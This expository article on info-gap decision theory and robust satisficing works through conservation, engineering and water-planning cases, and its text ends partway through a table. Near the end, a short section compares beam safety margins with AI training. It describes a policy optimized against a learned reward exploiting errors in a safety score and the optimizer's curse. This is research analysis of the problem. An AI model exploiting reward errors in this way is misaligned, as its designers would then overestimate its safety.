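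Even if the reply succeeds, analysts still have to choose the measure, and their choice can determine which policy counts as more robust. Suppose an unknown cost lies between 1 and 100. Policy X is satisfactory if the cost is below 20, and policy Y if it is above 20. Analysts could spread their simulated futures evenly over the range, or evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Neither spread is obviously the neutral one. Y passes in 81% of futures under the first, while X passes in 65% under the second.

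Info-gap avoids this problem because it measures distance from an estimate and doesn't count the possibilities inside a set. Ben-Haim denies that the sets imply a uniform distribution, since they are consistent with infinitely many distributions. His denial is fully convincing when the options depend on the same unknown, as in the feeding example, because the more robust option then succeeds in every case where the other does, whatever the probabilities. For policies A, B and C, however, the comparison depends on treating an error of 3 points in B as equivalent to an error of 1 point in A, which is hard to justify unless the two errors are about equally likely.

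### Plurality and approval voting

In their second challenge, Mogensen and Thorstad grant that robustness is desirable but ask why it should go with satisficing. An agent could instead choose the option that is *best* under the largest share of distributions. Martin Starr proposed this rule, the domain criterion, in 1966, and RAND's researchers cite it as an inspiration. Simon's reason for satisficing doesn't answer this challenge, because it applies to people who search through options one at a time, whereas RDM analysts compare a list of policies side by side.

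The philosophers answer this using voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter and each policy as a candidate. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, where each voter backs only their favourite candidate, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, where each voter backs every candidate they find satisfactory.

A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that a popular policy can lose when it is split into similar versions. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins. If the organizers replace it with two versions that differ only in the size of the subsidy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, so the tax alone would still lose. This matters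 for policy analysis because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

Approval voting avoids the flaw only if the standard for approval doesn't depend on the other candidates. RDM analysts often judge a policy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best result available in the same future, so adding a better option can make a satisfactory policy unsatisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed, absolute threshold. They add that if no available policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

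The same problem can arise in info-gap. Suppose designers set the threshold at 30% of the highest estimate. If only A and B are available, the threshold is 2.1 and A is more robust than B (1.90 against 1.63). Adding C raises the threshold to 3.6. Robustness becomes 0.40 for A, 1.13 for B and 1.05 for C, so adding C makes the agent switch from A to B, even though it doesn't choose C.

The voting argument works well against Starr's rule, but it does not favour satisficing over every alternative. Maxmin, entropic risk and averaging an option's value over all the distributions also score each option independently, so splitting an option into near-copies cannot make a rival win. Mogensen and Thorstad reject maxmin for a separate reason, its dependence on extreme distributions. They acknowledge that some other voting method without a threshold may be better than approval voting, and consider this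 the strongest remaining obstacle to their defence.

Like info-gap robustness, approval voting does not account for the size of a shortfall. With a threshold of 3, a policy that earns 3.1 under 90% of the distributions and −50 under the rest beats one that earns 10 under 80% and 2.9 under the rest.

In *General-Purpose Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (2025), Thorstad defends a more modest view of RDM as a heuristic, a practical procedure that helps institutions decide, rather than a definition of what makes a decision right. London's planners, for example, had to choose the height of a flood wall meant to last until 2100, although climate models could not reliably predict local water levels. A heuristic must be judged by its results, but Mogensen and Thorstad had already pointed out that the long-run results of such decisions are not yet available.

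## What did info-gap recommend in conservation, and how good is the evidence?

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small, scattered populations in South-East Asia. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and captive breeding had the highest expected utility. In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) applied info-gap to the same problem.

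The simplified problem has three actions and four threats. For each threat, an action's utility is the probability that a rhino population lasts 30 years if that is the threat it faces. "Demographic accidents" are chance events that can wipe out a small population, such as a run of male births.

| Threat | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
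| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.095** | **0.140** | **0.195** |

The numbers are illustrative. Regan and colleagues based the probabilities on their reading of the literature and assigned the utilities "subjectively". They also assumed that a population faces only one threat at a time, although they thought the rhinos probably faced all four at once. They stressed that they were not trying to replace the 1987 analysis.

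In the error model, every number in the table may be wrong by up to a fraction α of its value, but the probabilities must still add up to 1. At α = 0.2, for example, a utility of 0.9 could be as low as 0.72, and a probability of 0.5 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Captive breeding is best if the table is exactly right. Regan and colleagues report that the new reserve becomes better at a horizon of about 0.15, and that captive breeding is the worst of the three actions beyond 0.4. A planner who would accept an expected utility of 0.07 should therefore choose the reserve, which has a robustness of about 0.34 at that threshold, while one who needs 0.12 should choose captive breeding and accept low robustness. No action reaches a threshold above 0.2.

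### Recomputing the curves

The error model that the paper states gives different numbers. An action's worst expected utility at horizon α takes two steps to find.

1. Every utility falls by the fraction α, which multiplies the expected utility by 1 − α.
2. Probability moves towards the threat that the action handles worst, which is demographic accidents for all three actions. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5(1 + α). The other three probabilities also total 0.5, so each of them falls by the full fraction α.

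For captive breeding, demographic accidents contribute 0.005 to the expected utility and the other threats contribute 0.19. The second step therefore adds 0.005α and removes 0.19α. The same calculation for each action gives these worst cases:

- captive breeding: (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α)
- new reserve: (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α)
- translocation: (1 − α)(0.095 − 0.045α)

The curves for captive breeding and the reserve cross where 0.135α = 0.055, at a horizon of about 0.41. This differs from the published figure, in which they cross near 0.15. At 0.15, the formulas still put captive breeding well ahead, by 0.142 to 0.113, and it does not fall below translocation until 0.71. The robustness of each action is as follows:

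| Threshold | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | Captive breeding |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 | Captive breeding |
| 0.07 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.19 | Reserve, barely |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 | Reserve |

At the threshold of 0.07, where the paper recommends the reserve, the two leading actions are almost tied. A planner would prefer the reserve only if a 7% chance of survival were acceptable, which is half the chance the paper estimates for it. The source of the discrepancy is unclear. Letting the probabilities vary without adding up to 1 doesn't explain it, because every curve would then be (1 − α)² times its starting value and captive breeding would lead throughout.

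The curves cross only because the probabilities are uncertain. If only the utilities were uncertain, all three curves would shrink in proportion and never meet. Captive breeding loses its lead because its utilities are uneven, at 0.9 against poaching and 0.01 against demographic accidents. Raising the 0.01 to 0.05, the value for translocation, would move the crossing to a horizon of 0.65 and a threshold just under 0.04. Raising it to 0.09, the value for the reserve, would keep captive breeding ahead at every horizon below 1. The case for the reserve therefore depends heavily on the single value of 0.01, which is an illustrative guess.

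A maxmin planner would choose captive breeding when considering errors of up to 30%, and the reserve when considering errors of up to 50%.

### What happened to the rhinos

Regan and colleagues report that captive breeding initially failed to increase the rhinos' numbers and that capturing wild animals seriously harmed at least some populations. They suggest that the 1987 analysis may have left out relevant threats, treated overlapping threats as separate, ignored changes over time or used the wrong numbers. They add that the analysis may have been right and the poor results may have been bad luck.

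Its later record is better. *Two Sumatran rhinos at an Indonesian sanctuary are pregnant* (Villellas, 2026) reports that the International Rhino Foundation, the Indonesian government and the zoo operator Taman Safari Indonesia built a sanctuary in Sumatra's Way Kambas National Park in 1996. Its rhinos roam the forest and see people mainly for medical care and reproductive checks. The first calf was born in 2012 and the second in 2016. The International Rhino Foundation's *Latest Sumatran Rhino News* reports that a third was born in 2022 to Rosa, who had lost eight earlier pregnancies.

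Two more calves were born in 2023, one of them to Delilah, who was herself the second calf born at the sanctuary. The foundation's director, Nina Fascione, said at the time that the number of captive pairs in the world able to breed had risen from one to three in two years, according to International Rhino Foundation's *Rhino Born at the Sumatran Rhino Sanctuary Gives Birth*. In October 2026 the Indonesian government announced that Delilah and her mother, Ratu, were both pregnant and due in May 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sumatra Rhino Pregnancies Nurse Hope for Endangered Species' Future* (2026). The sanctuary held ten rhinos and was full.

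The wild population has not recovered. Villellas gives the foundation's 2026 estimate of 34 to 47 animals, all in Indonesia. Save the Rhino's *New report urges holistic recovery approaches for all five rhino species* gives the same range for 2021 and adds that records of live rhinos in southern Sumatra have been scarce. The unchanged estimate is only weak evidence that the population is stable. According to Mongabay's *Javan rhino numbers plunge, Sumatran rhinos remain near extinction* (2025), the count is the least certain for any rhino species because the animals are few and elusive and live in rugged, remote terrain. Sufa's *Pregnancies of two Sumatran rhinos raise hope for conservation efforts* (2026) gives a higher figure of fewer than 80.

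A reserve is not a safe alternative either. All of the roughly 50 surviving Javan rhinos live in one national park, Ujung Kulon. Villellas reports that members of a poaching gang confessed to killing 18 to 26 Javan rhinos from 2019 to 2023. Mongabay reports that Indonesia is now discussing a captive breeding programme as insurance for the species.

Neither captive breeding's early failure nor the recent births can settle whether info-gap or expected utility was the right decision rule. Both rules recommend captive breeding at a threshold of 0.12, so they disagree only about planners who would settle for much less. Nobody observed what would have happened to the same rhinos with a new reserve and no captures. The actions also overlap, since the breeding sanctuary is inside a national park.

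Even a well-controlled experiment on one population would reveal very little. In the table, a population has a 19.5% chance of lasting 30 years with captive breeding and a 14% chance with a reserve, so it would probably go extinct either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 700 populations for each action.

Later events suggest that the table's 0.01 for captive breeding under demographic accidents is too low. Villellas cites rhino specialists who say that females ovulate only in response to mating, and that long periods without a mate are linked to cysts and fibroids that can leave them permanently infertile. The wild rhinos are split into as many as ten subpopulations, and only the one in Gunung Leuser is thought large enough to last. A breeding centre can bring isolated animals together, which is a reason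 to raise the figure, though Rosa's eight lost pregnancies are a reason not to raise it very far. A planner could use evidence from a few animals to revise this figure, but not to decide whether to maximize expected utility or robustness.

### Looking for geckos on Barrow Island

The rhino study used invented inputs to demonstrate a method, whereas *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a real surveillance programme. Barrow Island, off Western Australia, has been a nature reserve since 1910, and construction of a natural gas plant began there in 2009. As a condition of approval, the plant's operators must run surveillance with at least an 80% chance of detecting an introduced species. One concern is the Asian house gecko, which travels in cargo, competes with native geckos and carries new parasites.

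The operators have to decide how small a population the surveillance should be able to find. This number, K, largely determines the cost. Suppose each unit of surveillance has a chance q of detecting any one gecko. The chance that N units miss all K geckos is (1 − q)^(N·K). Setting this to 20% gives

N = ln(0.2) / (K ln(1 − q))

If q is 1%, for example, the programme needs 20 units to find a population of eight but 8 units to find a population of twenty. If q is really 0.5%, it needs about twice as many units in both cases. The full model has six surveillance methods and divides the island into zones by risk, but the number of units is still proportional to 1/K.

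Liu and colleagues treated 40 numbers as uncertain, including K, the detection rates, the area each unit covers and the places where geckos are likely to settle. Experts supplied most of the estimates. The info-gap sets allowed every number to be wrong by the same fraction, and the requirement was to stay within a budget.

With K at 8, the estimated cost was AU$11,143. A budget of AU$40,000, about 3.6 times as much, would be enough if no estimate was wrong by more than 37.5%. With K at 20, AU$38,572 would cover errors of up to 50%. Of the four values of K compared (6, 8, 10 and 20), K = 20 had the lowest estimated cost, the highest robustness at any given budget and the best opportuneness.

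The robustness curves don't cross, so info-gap doesn't change the ranking, and a robust satisficer would choose the same K as a plain cost minimizer. Info-gap does add an estimate of how much spare money the programme needs, which is useful to a manager whose figures are mostly expert guesses.

That ranking also doesn't make 20 the best choice. A programme designed to find 20 geckos is cheaper because it can miss smaller groups, but Liu and colleagues note that 20 geckos would probably be harder to eradicate than eight and do more damage. They advise against raising K further and leave the link between surveillance and eradication to later work. Robustness in their model covers errors in 40 parameters, but not the fact that the objective leaves out eradication costs. A learned reward that leaves out something people care about has the same problem.

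The study is also ambiguous about K, treating it both as a setting for managers to choose and as an estimate that could be wrong by the same fraction as a detection rate. If managers choose K, they can't be wrong about its value, though they may choose unwisely.

The study does not test its recommendation in the field. Its main field result is the eradication of seven geckos found on the island in 2015, which helped experts arrive at the estimate of eight. The analysis therefore shows how the predicted cost changes with errors, but not whether a programme designed this way finds geckos sooner or costs less than one designed differently.

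### When the ranking changes and when it doesn't

Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics* summarizes other applications, and in several of them allowing for uncertainty changed little. Arnold and colleagues (2014) compared ways of managing water and vegetation along Namibia's Kuiseb River. Uncertainty about floods lowered the expected results but hardly affected which strategy did best for each objective. Post van der Burg and colleagues (2014) compared strategies for protecting burrowing owls in Nebraska. The strategy that maximized the number of owls remained robust when there was enough money to manage every site, and with a smaller budget there was only a slight trade-off between expected results and robustness.

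Elsewhere the recommendation depended on how the analysts described the errors. Chisholm and Wintle (2012) compared conserving native vegetation with planting exotic timber when the future prices of carbon and water were uncertain. If both prices could be wrong by the same fraction, conservation was more robust for high reward thresholds and the plantation for low ones. If the carbon price was much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became more robust. They concluded that analysts should use whatever they know about the uncertainties, or at least justify treating them as equal. Hayes and colleagues also criticized the choice of error model, among other things, in their review of ecological uses.

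An info-gap recommendation can depend as much on the goal as on the errors. Yokomizo and colleagues (2012) studied whether to introduce commercial plants that might escape and become weeds. Greater uncertainty made introduction more likely when the aim was to maximize net benefit, and less likely when the aim was to avoid losses.

A change in ranking is useful because it identifies a decision that could be wrong if the estimates are wrong, but it doesn't show that the new first choice would do better. To show that, researchers would have to compare the results of the two choices over many similar decisions, or in simulations where the true values don't come from the analyst's own error model. An option chosen for its robustness under that model is certain to look good when the same model is used to test it.

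### How many greylag geese to shoot

One info-gap analysis supported an international decision. The greylag goose population of north-western and south-western Europe has increased more than sevenfold since the 1980s, and the geese damage crops and endanger aircraft. In 2020 the countries concerned agreed to reduce the population by 15% over ten years by shooting more birds. Aarhus University's *Managing the Offtake of Greylag Geese from Two Management Units* describes this agreement and cites Johnson and Koffijberg (2021) as the analysis behind it.

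Johnson and Koffijberg had to work with contradictory official figures. The management plan put the winter population at 900,000 to 1.2 million and the number killed each year at about 450,000, which implies that people kill about 30% of the geese annually. Yet national counts had been growing by about 3.8% a year. From the birds' body weight and age at first breeding, the two biologists estimated that the population would grow by about 16% a year if nobody shot any. For it to grow by only 3.8%, people would have to be killing about 10% of the geese each year (1 − 1.038/1.159), and a rate above 14% would make the population shrink. If the reported kill was correct, there were 2.5 to 3 times as many geese as counted, whereas if the counts were correct, the reported kill was almost three times too high.

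They then looked for a change in the reported kill that would keep the population steady or reduce it by no more than 4% a year. They let the true population be anything from 0.5 to 3.5 times the count, and the true kill anything from 0.2 to 1 times the reported number. Increasing the kill by 40% met the goal for more combinations than any other change, but it still missed the goal in 86% of all combinations. A broad range of other changes did about equally well.

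Johnson and Koffijberg call this an info-gap analysis, but it fixes the ranges in advance and measures the share of combinations in which each option succeeds, whereas info-gap expands a set around an estimate until the option fails. Their method is closer to Robust Decision Making, and it raises Mogensen and Thorstad's question about how to weight the possibilities. For example, spreading the population factor evenly from 0.5 to 3.5 gives undercounts five times as much weight as overcounts, while spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale would give them less than twice as much.

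A standard info-gap analysis centred on the official figures would have led to very different advice. With a 30% kill rate, the growth model predicts the population will fall by about 19% a year, so the analysis would have favoured cutting the reported kill by roughly half. Johnson and Koffijberg had good reason to distrust those figures, since the geese had been increasing. But their own model implied that the population would keep growing without more shooting, while recent counts suggested that growth had already stopped. They thought that the winter population might be smaller than they had assumed, that people might already be shooting more birds, or that something other than shooting might be limiting the geese.

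The countries treated the analysis as temporary, and the working group planned to stop using it in 2023. Aarhus University thought it would probably miss the population targets because it combined two groups, the migratory geese of Scandinavia and the mostly resident geese in and around the Netherlands. Researchers built a replacement that models the two groups separately and rates each outcome by how satisfied the member countries would be with the resulting numbers. Fifty strategies scored above 0.85 for satisfaction. Aarhus University advises choosing among such strategies on feasibility, cost and law, which is close to satisficing in Simon's original sense. In June 2023 the countries decided to focus on strategies with a lot of hunting between August and March.

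Better models have not solved the problem of poor data. *Discover the European Goose Management YouTube channel*, a report by the European hunting federation FACE on the working group's June 2025 meeting, says that the countries still could not base greylag hunting levels on a regularly updated population model, partly because they continued to overestimate the number of geese shot under special permits. The federation adds that the populations are in good condition and that current hunting is considered sustainable, though its members have an interest in that conclusion. Until the countries have a reliable count of the geese they shoot, it will be hard to tell whether the 2020 agreement raised the kill by close to 40%, or whether a different increase would have worked better.

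## How has info-gap fared against other methods in engineering?

Engineers often have a computer model of the system they are planning, so researchers can run info-gap and another method on the same model and compare the resulting plans. Conservation planners, by contrast, rarely find out whether a different decision rule would have served them better. Satisficing also suits engineering because engineers already state many requirements as limits.

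### Why engineers work to limits

Engineers often design a bridge to carry a specified load rather than to be as strong as the budget allows. In *Robust-Satisficing in Engineering Design*, Ben-Haim (2008) begins his explanation of this practice with incentives. Hammurabi's Code, the law of ancient Babylonia, imposed extreme penalties for design failures, and engineers are still legally liable for them. A builder therefore has much more to lose by missing the specification than to gain by exceeding it. Info-gap treats every shortfall as equally bad, which is more reasonable here than it was for the investor with $900,000, because a beam that breaks at 99% of the required load has still broken.

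Ben-Haim's main answer, however, is uncertainty, and a small example shows why it matters. Technion lists a cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end, among the engineering applications of info-gap. Suppose that a steel cantilever is 2 metres long and 50 mm wide, and that the designer has to choose its depth. The beam will carry an evenly spread load of about 4 kilonewtons per metre, roughly the weight of 400 kg on each metre. The stress in the steel, which is the internal force per unit of area, must not exceed 150 megapascals (MPa). Ignoring the beam's own weight, the stress is highest at the wall, where

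stress = 3wL² / (bh²)

Here w is the load per metre, L the length, b the width and h the depth. A beam 100 mm deep has an estimated stress of 96 MPa.

The designer doesn't know how probable a heavier load is, so let the true load differ from the estimate by up to a fraction α. The worst stress is then 96 × (1 + α), which reaches 150 MPa at α = 0.56. The beam therefore tolerates a load 56% heavier than the estimate. Repeating the calculation for other depths and stricter limits gives points on three robustness curves:

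| Depth | Mass | Estimated stress | Robustness at 150 MPa | At 120 MPa | At 100 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mm | 63 kg | 150 MPa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 mm | 79 kg | 96 MPa | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 120 mm | 94 kg | 67 MPa | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A designer who minimized mass, subject to meeting the 150 MPa limit at the estimated load, would choose the 80 mm beam. It has no robustness, because minimizing mass removes steel until the stress reaches the limit. The engineer Jim Hall notes that robustness is "seldom cost free", and here a tolerance of 56% requires 25% more steel.

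For this beam, robustness is the limit divided by the estimated stress, minus one. Engineers already call that ratio a safety factor, so info-gap adds nothing new here. It is more useful when several things are uncertain. Suppose corrosion could also reduce the depth, by 10% at α = 1 and by proportionally less at smaller values. The robustness of the 100 mm beam then falls from 0.56 to 0.43. If the reduction at α = 1 were 30%, robustness would fall to 0.30. The designer gets a single number for both threats, but must first judge how much corrosion is comparable to a given error in the load.

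### Climate policy

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues used info-gap and Robust Decision Making (RDM) to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Lempert had helped develop RDM, and Hall had published several info-gap studies. Their problem included a possible threshold in the climate system, uncertainty about where it lies, and the chance to learn about it over time.

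According to Sniedovich's review in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a 2011 draft compared four strategies under 2,662 possible futures. It used a version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, modified so that a major Atlantic current collapses if carbon dioxide exceeds an uncertain level.

Info-gap and robust decision making (RDM) led to "similar but not identical" policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues identify differences in the order of the analysis, the treatment of losses and gains, and the use of imprecise probabilities. An info-gap analyst starts from an estimate. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes RDM analysts as testing strategies first and then identifying the futures that matter for policy. Info-gap analysts measure losses and gains separately, through robustness and opportuneness, whereas RDM analysts often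 use regret.

The agreement is reassuring about the choice of method, but it is weak evidence that the policies are good, because both analyses relied on the same climate model and an error in it could have made both wrong.

Sniedovich made two practical objections in his review. The draft did not specify the reward function, so he could not check the results. He also saw no reason to search outwards from an estimate when there were so few futures. Four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, and an analyst could inspect them all. This is a fair objection to using info-gap to save computing effort, but the analyst would still have to summarize the results, which requires deciding how much each future should count.

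The review also disputes the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options. Ben-Haim tells the decision-maker in his books to choose the most robust option, which ranks the options, though the ranking can change with the threshold. Hall and colleagues' description fits an analyst who shows policymakers the whole curve and lets them choose.

### London's water supply

Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared info-gap with RDM for the Thames water system, which supplies London. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues report in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* that the two methods identified different plans as best. The info-gap analysis varied river flows with monthly factors that moved away from their middle values in regular steps.

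Roach and colleagues, citing the London study, point out a weakness in this procedure. When analysts increase all the uncertain quantities in proportion, they leave some combinations untested. With three levels of drought and three of demand, for example, there are nine combinations, but raising both together tests only three. The gaps are harmless if more drought and more demand always make things worse, because the worst case then combines the highest level of each. But the procedure can miss a failure if the effects are less regular, as they are when the timing of a drought matters as well as its size.

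Matrosov, Padula and Harou (2013), in *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty*, compared RDM with economic optimization on the same system. Thames Water, London's water company, later used elements of both approaches. Its *Final Water Resources Management Plan 2019* (2020) describes a cost optimizer, a robust search over several criteria using a genetic algorithm, and a test of how well plans adapt along 256 pathways. Info-gap does not appear among the plan's headings.

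The company followed industry guidance that has planners score the complexity of each area's problem before choosing a method. London scored 20 out of 22, while the small Henley zone scored 3. For London and two other difficult zones, the company adopted more advanced methods and extended the planning period from 25 to 80 years. It also used the 80-year period for the three simpler zones so that it could consider water transfers between them.

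### Water for northern Sussex

Roach and colleagues' own 2016 comparison shows most clearly why two methods can lead to different plans. They studied Southern Water's Sussex North zone, a seriously water-stressed part of south-east England. The company could build a reservoir, re-use treated waste water, desalinate seawater, store water underground, or add pipelines and river abstraction points. A plan combined some of these options and assigned each to one of five ten-year construction periods.

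River flows and demand were uncertain. Roach and colleagues made 72 flow scenarios by shuffling seasons from the historical record and adjusting them to climate projections. They combined these with four demand forecasts to get 288 futures, and simulated 50 years of each in daily steps.

Roach and colleagues based the requirement on past service. In the model's reconstruction of the previous 50 years, the main reservoir fell below its acceptable level on 20 of 18,263 days, with a total deficit of 388 million litres. They multiplied the share of deficit days by the total deficit to get a risk score of 0.425. Customers had accepted that level of service, so a plan was acceptable in any future where its score was 0.425 or lower. The score is convenient but crude, since ten deficit days with twice the total deficit would get the same score.

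They compared two ways to measure a plan's robustness:

- Robust optimization counted the plan's successes across all 288 futures.
- Their version of info-gap ranked the flow and demand scenarios by severity, started from the middle of both rankings, and moved outwards through neighbouring futures until failures blocked every route. It counted only the successes it reached.

The second method differs from the usual info-gap calculation, which measures the distance to the first failure. Roach and colleagues introduced it because their 72 river-flow scenarios had no natural distance between them.

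Roach and colleagues also generated plans differently for the two methods. For robust optimization, they used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combined and altered the best plans, with 200 plans in each of 500 generations. For info-gap, they drew 28,000 plans at random. They did not compare running times in detail, but these settings allow up to 28.8 million simulations for robust optimization and 8.1 million for info-gap.

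Robust optimization found cheaper plans than info-gap at every level of robustness. Under info-gap, doing nothing scored 0% for robustness, and reaching 2% cost more than £60 million. Every plan that scored above 60%, under either method, included a new abstraction point on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. The info-gap plans often added a large new reservoir at the start, while the robust-optimization plans tended to start with waste-water re-use and add smaller sources later.

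Delay explains part of the saving. The reservoir supplies 26 million litres a day and costs £47.8 million to build. Re-use and underground storage together supply 24 million and cost £47.5 million. But at the study's 3% discount rate, the £10.8 million for underground storage counts as £6.0 million if the company builds it 20 years later.

The info-gap plans needed more water early because of what Roach and colleagues call blocking. Suppose seven futures are ranked from mildest to most severe, and a plan fails only in the fifth. Info-gap starts from the fourth, counts futures one to four and stops at the fifth, for a score of 57%. Robust optimization also counts the sixth and seventh, for a score of 86%. A plan can fail in a milder future and succeed in a harsher one if the milder future has a drought before the new supplies are ready.

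Part of the cost difference therefore follows from how the two methods count successes. Every success under info-gap also counts under robust optimization, so a plan's info-gap score can't be higher than its robust optimization score. If both methods examine the same plans, the cheapest plan that reaches 70% under info-gap must cost at least as much as the cheapest that does so under robust optimization. The result shows that this version of info-gap is a stricter test, not that it wastes money. Whether the stricter test is worth the extra money depends on whether a failure near the middle of the range matters more than one at the edge.

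The severity ranking weakens the case for paying. Roach and colleagues ranked the river flows by how badly the *existing* system would cope with them. A new reservoir changes which droughts are hardest, so two futures ranked next to each other may be very different for the new plan. Starting the search from a milder or more severe future made little difference to the plans above 50% robustness, but all three searches used the same ranking.

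Southern Water's own plan included several of the same options but added the water more slowly. The company had built the River Arun scheme by 2015 and scheduled waste-water re-use for 2026. Under both methods, the plans added more water earlier, so considering many futures changed the plan whichever measure of robustness the analysts used.

### Why robustness measures disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explained such disagreements by dividing the calculation of robustness into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record in each future, such as the reward, the regret, or whether the result is acceptable, then selects which futures to use, and finally combines the results into one number.

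Policies A, B and C show how much these decisions matter, because a different policy comes out best under each criterion even though the data are the same. Suppose the possible futures are spread evenly over errors from −2 to +2 times each policy's error scale. A has the highest worst-case reward, at 2, and C has the highest average reward, at 12. B is the most likely to earn a reward of at least 3, doing so in 83% of futures, compared with 78% for C and 75% for A.

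McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures on three planning problems: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply under 125 futures, 19 ways to operate Lake Como in Italy under 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for the Waas, an imaginary Dutch river, under 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two plans in the same order. Some of the results were:

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
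|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and best case | 88% | 53% | 77% | 96% | 82% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

Peakedness describes how the results are distributed around the middle, not how good they are, so its disagreement with the average is unsurprising. Across all the pairs, the last step, combining the results, influenced agreement most consistently. The choice of futures also mattered, as the comparison of worst and best cases shows.

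The top row compares pessimistic maximizing (maxmin) with averaging over the futures. The two methods would have ranked the Waas plans almost identically, but in Adelaide they would have agreed on fewer than half of the pairs of plans. McPhail and colleagues expect agreement when one plan outperforms another in nearly every future. Pessimism can change the choice only when the options do well in different futures.

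They did not test info-gap. They considered it unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it starts from one expected future, and objected that it expands the uncertainty in every factor at the same rate. The second objection is too strong as a criticism of the theory, because analysts can give each quantity its own error scale, as in the corrosion example, although they still have to choose those scales.

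*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) includes info-gap in its classification and distinguishes methods partly by how they generate options and sample futures. In Sussex, the two methods differed in both respects and in how they measured robustness. Roach and colleagues thought the random sampling of plans had mattered less than they expected, but a cleaner test would have applied both robustness measures to the same plans.

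McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing a robustness measure that suits the problem. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so a threshold-based measure makes sense. If failure would be severe, planners should give more attention to bad futures. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures on European energy policy, advises analysts to use several. This is sensible when the measures agree on a plan, but if they disagree, someone still has to decide which kind of failure matters most.

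### From beams to learned rewards

The 80 mm beam has a close parallel in AI training. If designers maximize helpfulness subject to a minimum safety score, and extra safety reduces helpfulness, training will tend to push the policy down to that minimum. Any error in the safety score can then put the policy below the true requirement. As with the beam, the designers have to add a margin before they optimize.

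Choosing the size of that margin is harder for a learned reward. The beam's designer is unsure of the load but can trust the formula that converts load into stress, because it comes from mechanics and engineers have tested it on many other beams. With a learned reward, the formula itself is uncertain, because no physical law determines how it should score responses unlike any in the data.

Engineers also have requirements in real units. The beam's limit depends on the strength of steel, and the limit in Sussex came from 50 years of service that customers had accepted. A learned reward has no such natural limit.

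Perhaps the most important difference is that optimizing the beam doesn't make the error in the load larger. If the load is 30% heavier than expected, it is 30% heavier for all three beams, however much steel they use. But an agent that searches through more responses tends to pick one with a larger overestimate, because of the optimizer's curse. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the chosen option's average overestimate rises from 0.85 standard deviations with three options to 3.24 with a thousand. A horizon of 2 standard deviations would more than cover the average overestimate with three options but not with a thousand, even though the individual estimates are just as accurate.

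Engineers who search through many plans can have a milder version of this problem. The genetic algorithm in Sussex could examine up to 100,000 plans, and Roach and colleagues scored its plans on the same 288 futures that it had used to select them. Some plans may have scored well partly because they happened to suit those droughts. Planners can check for this by simulating new droughts, but designers need new human judgements to check a learned reward, and these are expensive and may repeat the original mistakes.

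Engineers can also often correct a mistake after making a decision. They can load a finished beam and measure how far it bends, and English water companies revise their plans every five years. The designers of an AI system can revise a learned reward too, but they cannot measure the true reward directly to see how far the system has missed it.

The problem with the severity ranking in Sussex is also likely to be worse for learned rewards. Designers might estimate error scales from how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree about the reference policy's responses. Those scales describe the errors that matter for the reference policy, but training can produce a policy for which quite different errors matter, just as a new reservoir changes which droughts threaten a region.

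## Is info-gap unsuited to severe uncertainty?

An info-gap calculation starts at the nominal estimate and works outwards until the option fails. Ben-Haim recommends it for cases where "our best models and data are highly uncertain", so the starting point may be badly wrong. Sniedovich considers this self-defeating because, if the estimate is a wild guess, the distance to the first failure describes the area around the guess, while the true value may lie elsewhere. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, compares the method to a treasure hunt in Australia. The searcher guesses that the treasure is near Brisbane and searches there, though it could be in the Simpson Desert or in Melbourne.

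This objection doesn't depend on the proof that info-gap is a form of maxmin, because whether a method is new doesn't determine whether it suits a problem.

### An option that fails next to the estimate

Suppose the result of a decision depends on an unknown number between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 50. Options F and G each earn 10 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, and the threshold is 5.

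| Option | Fails when the number is | Robustness | Share of the range where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
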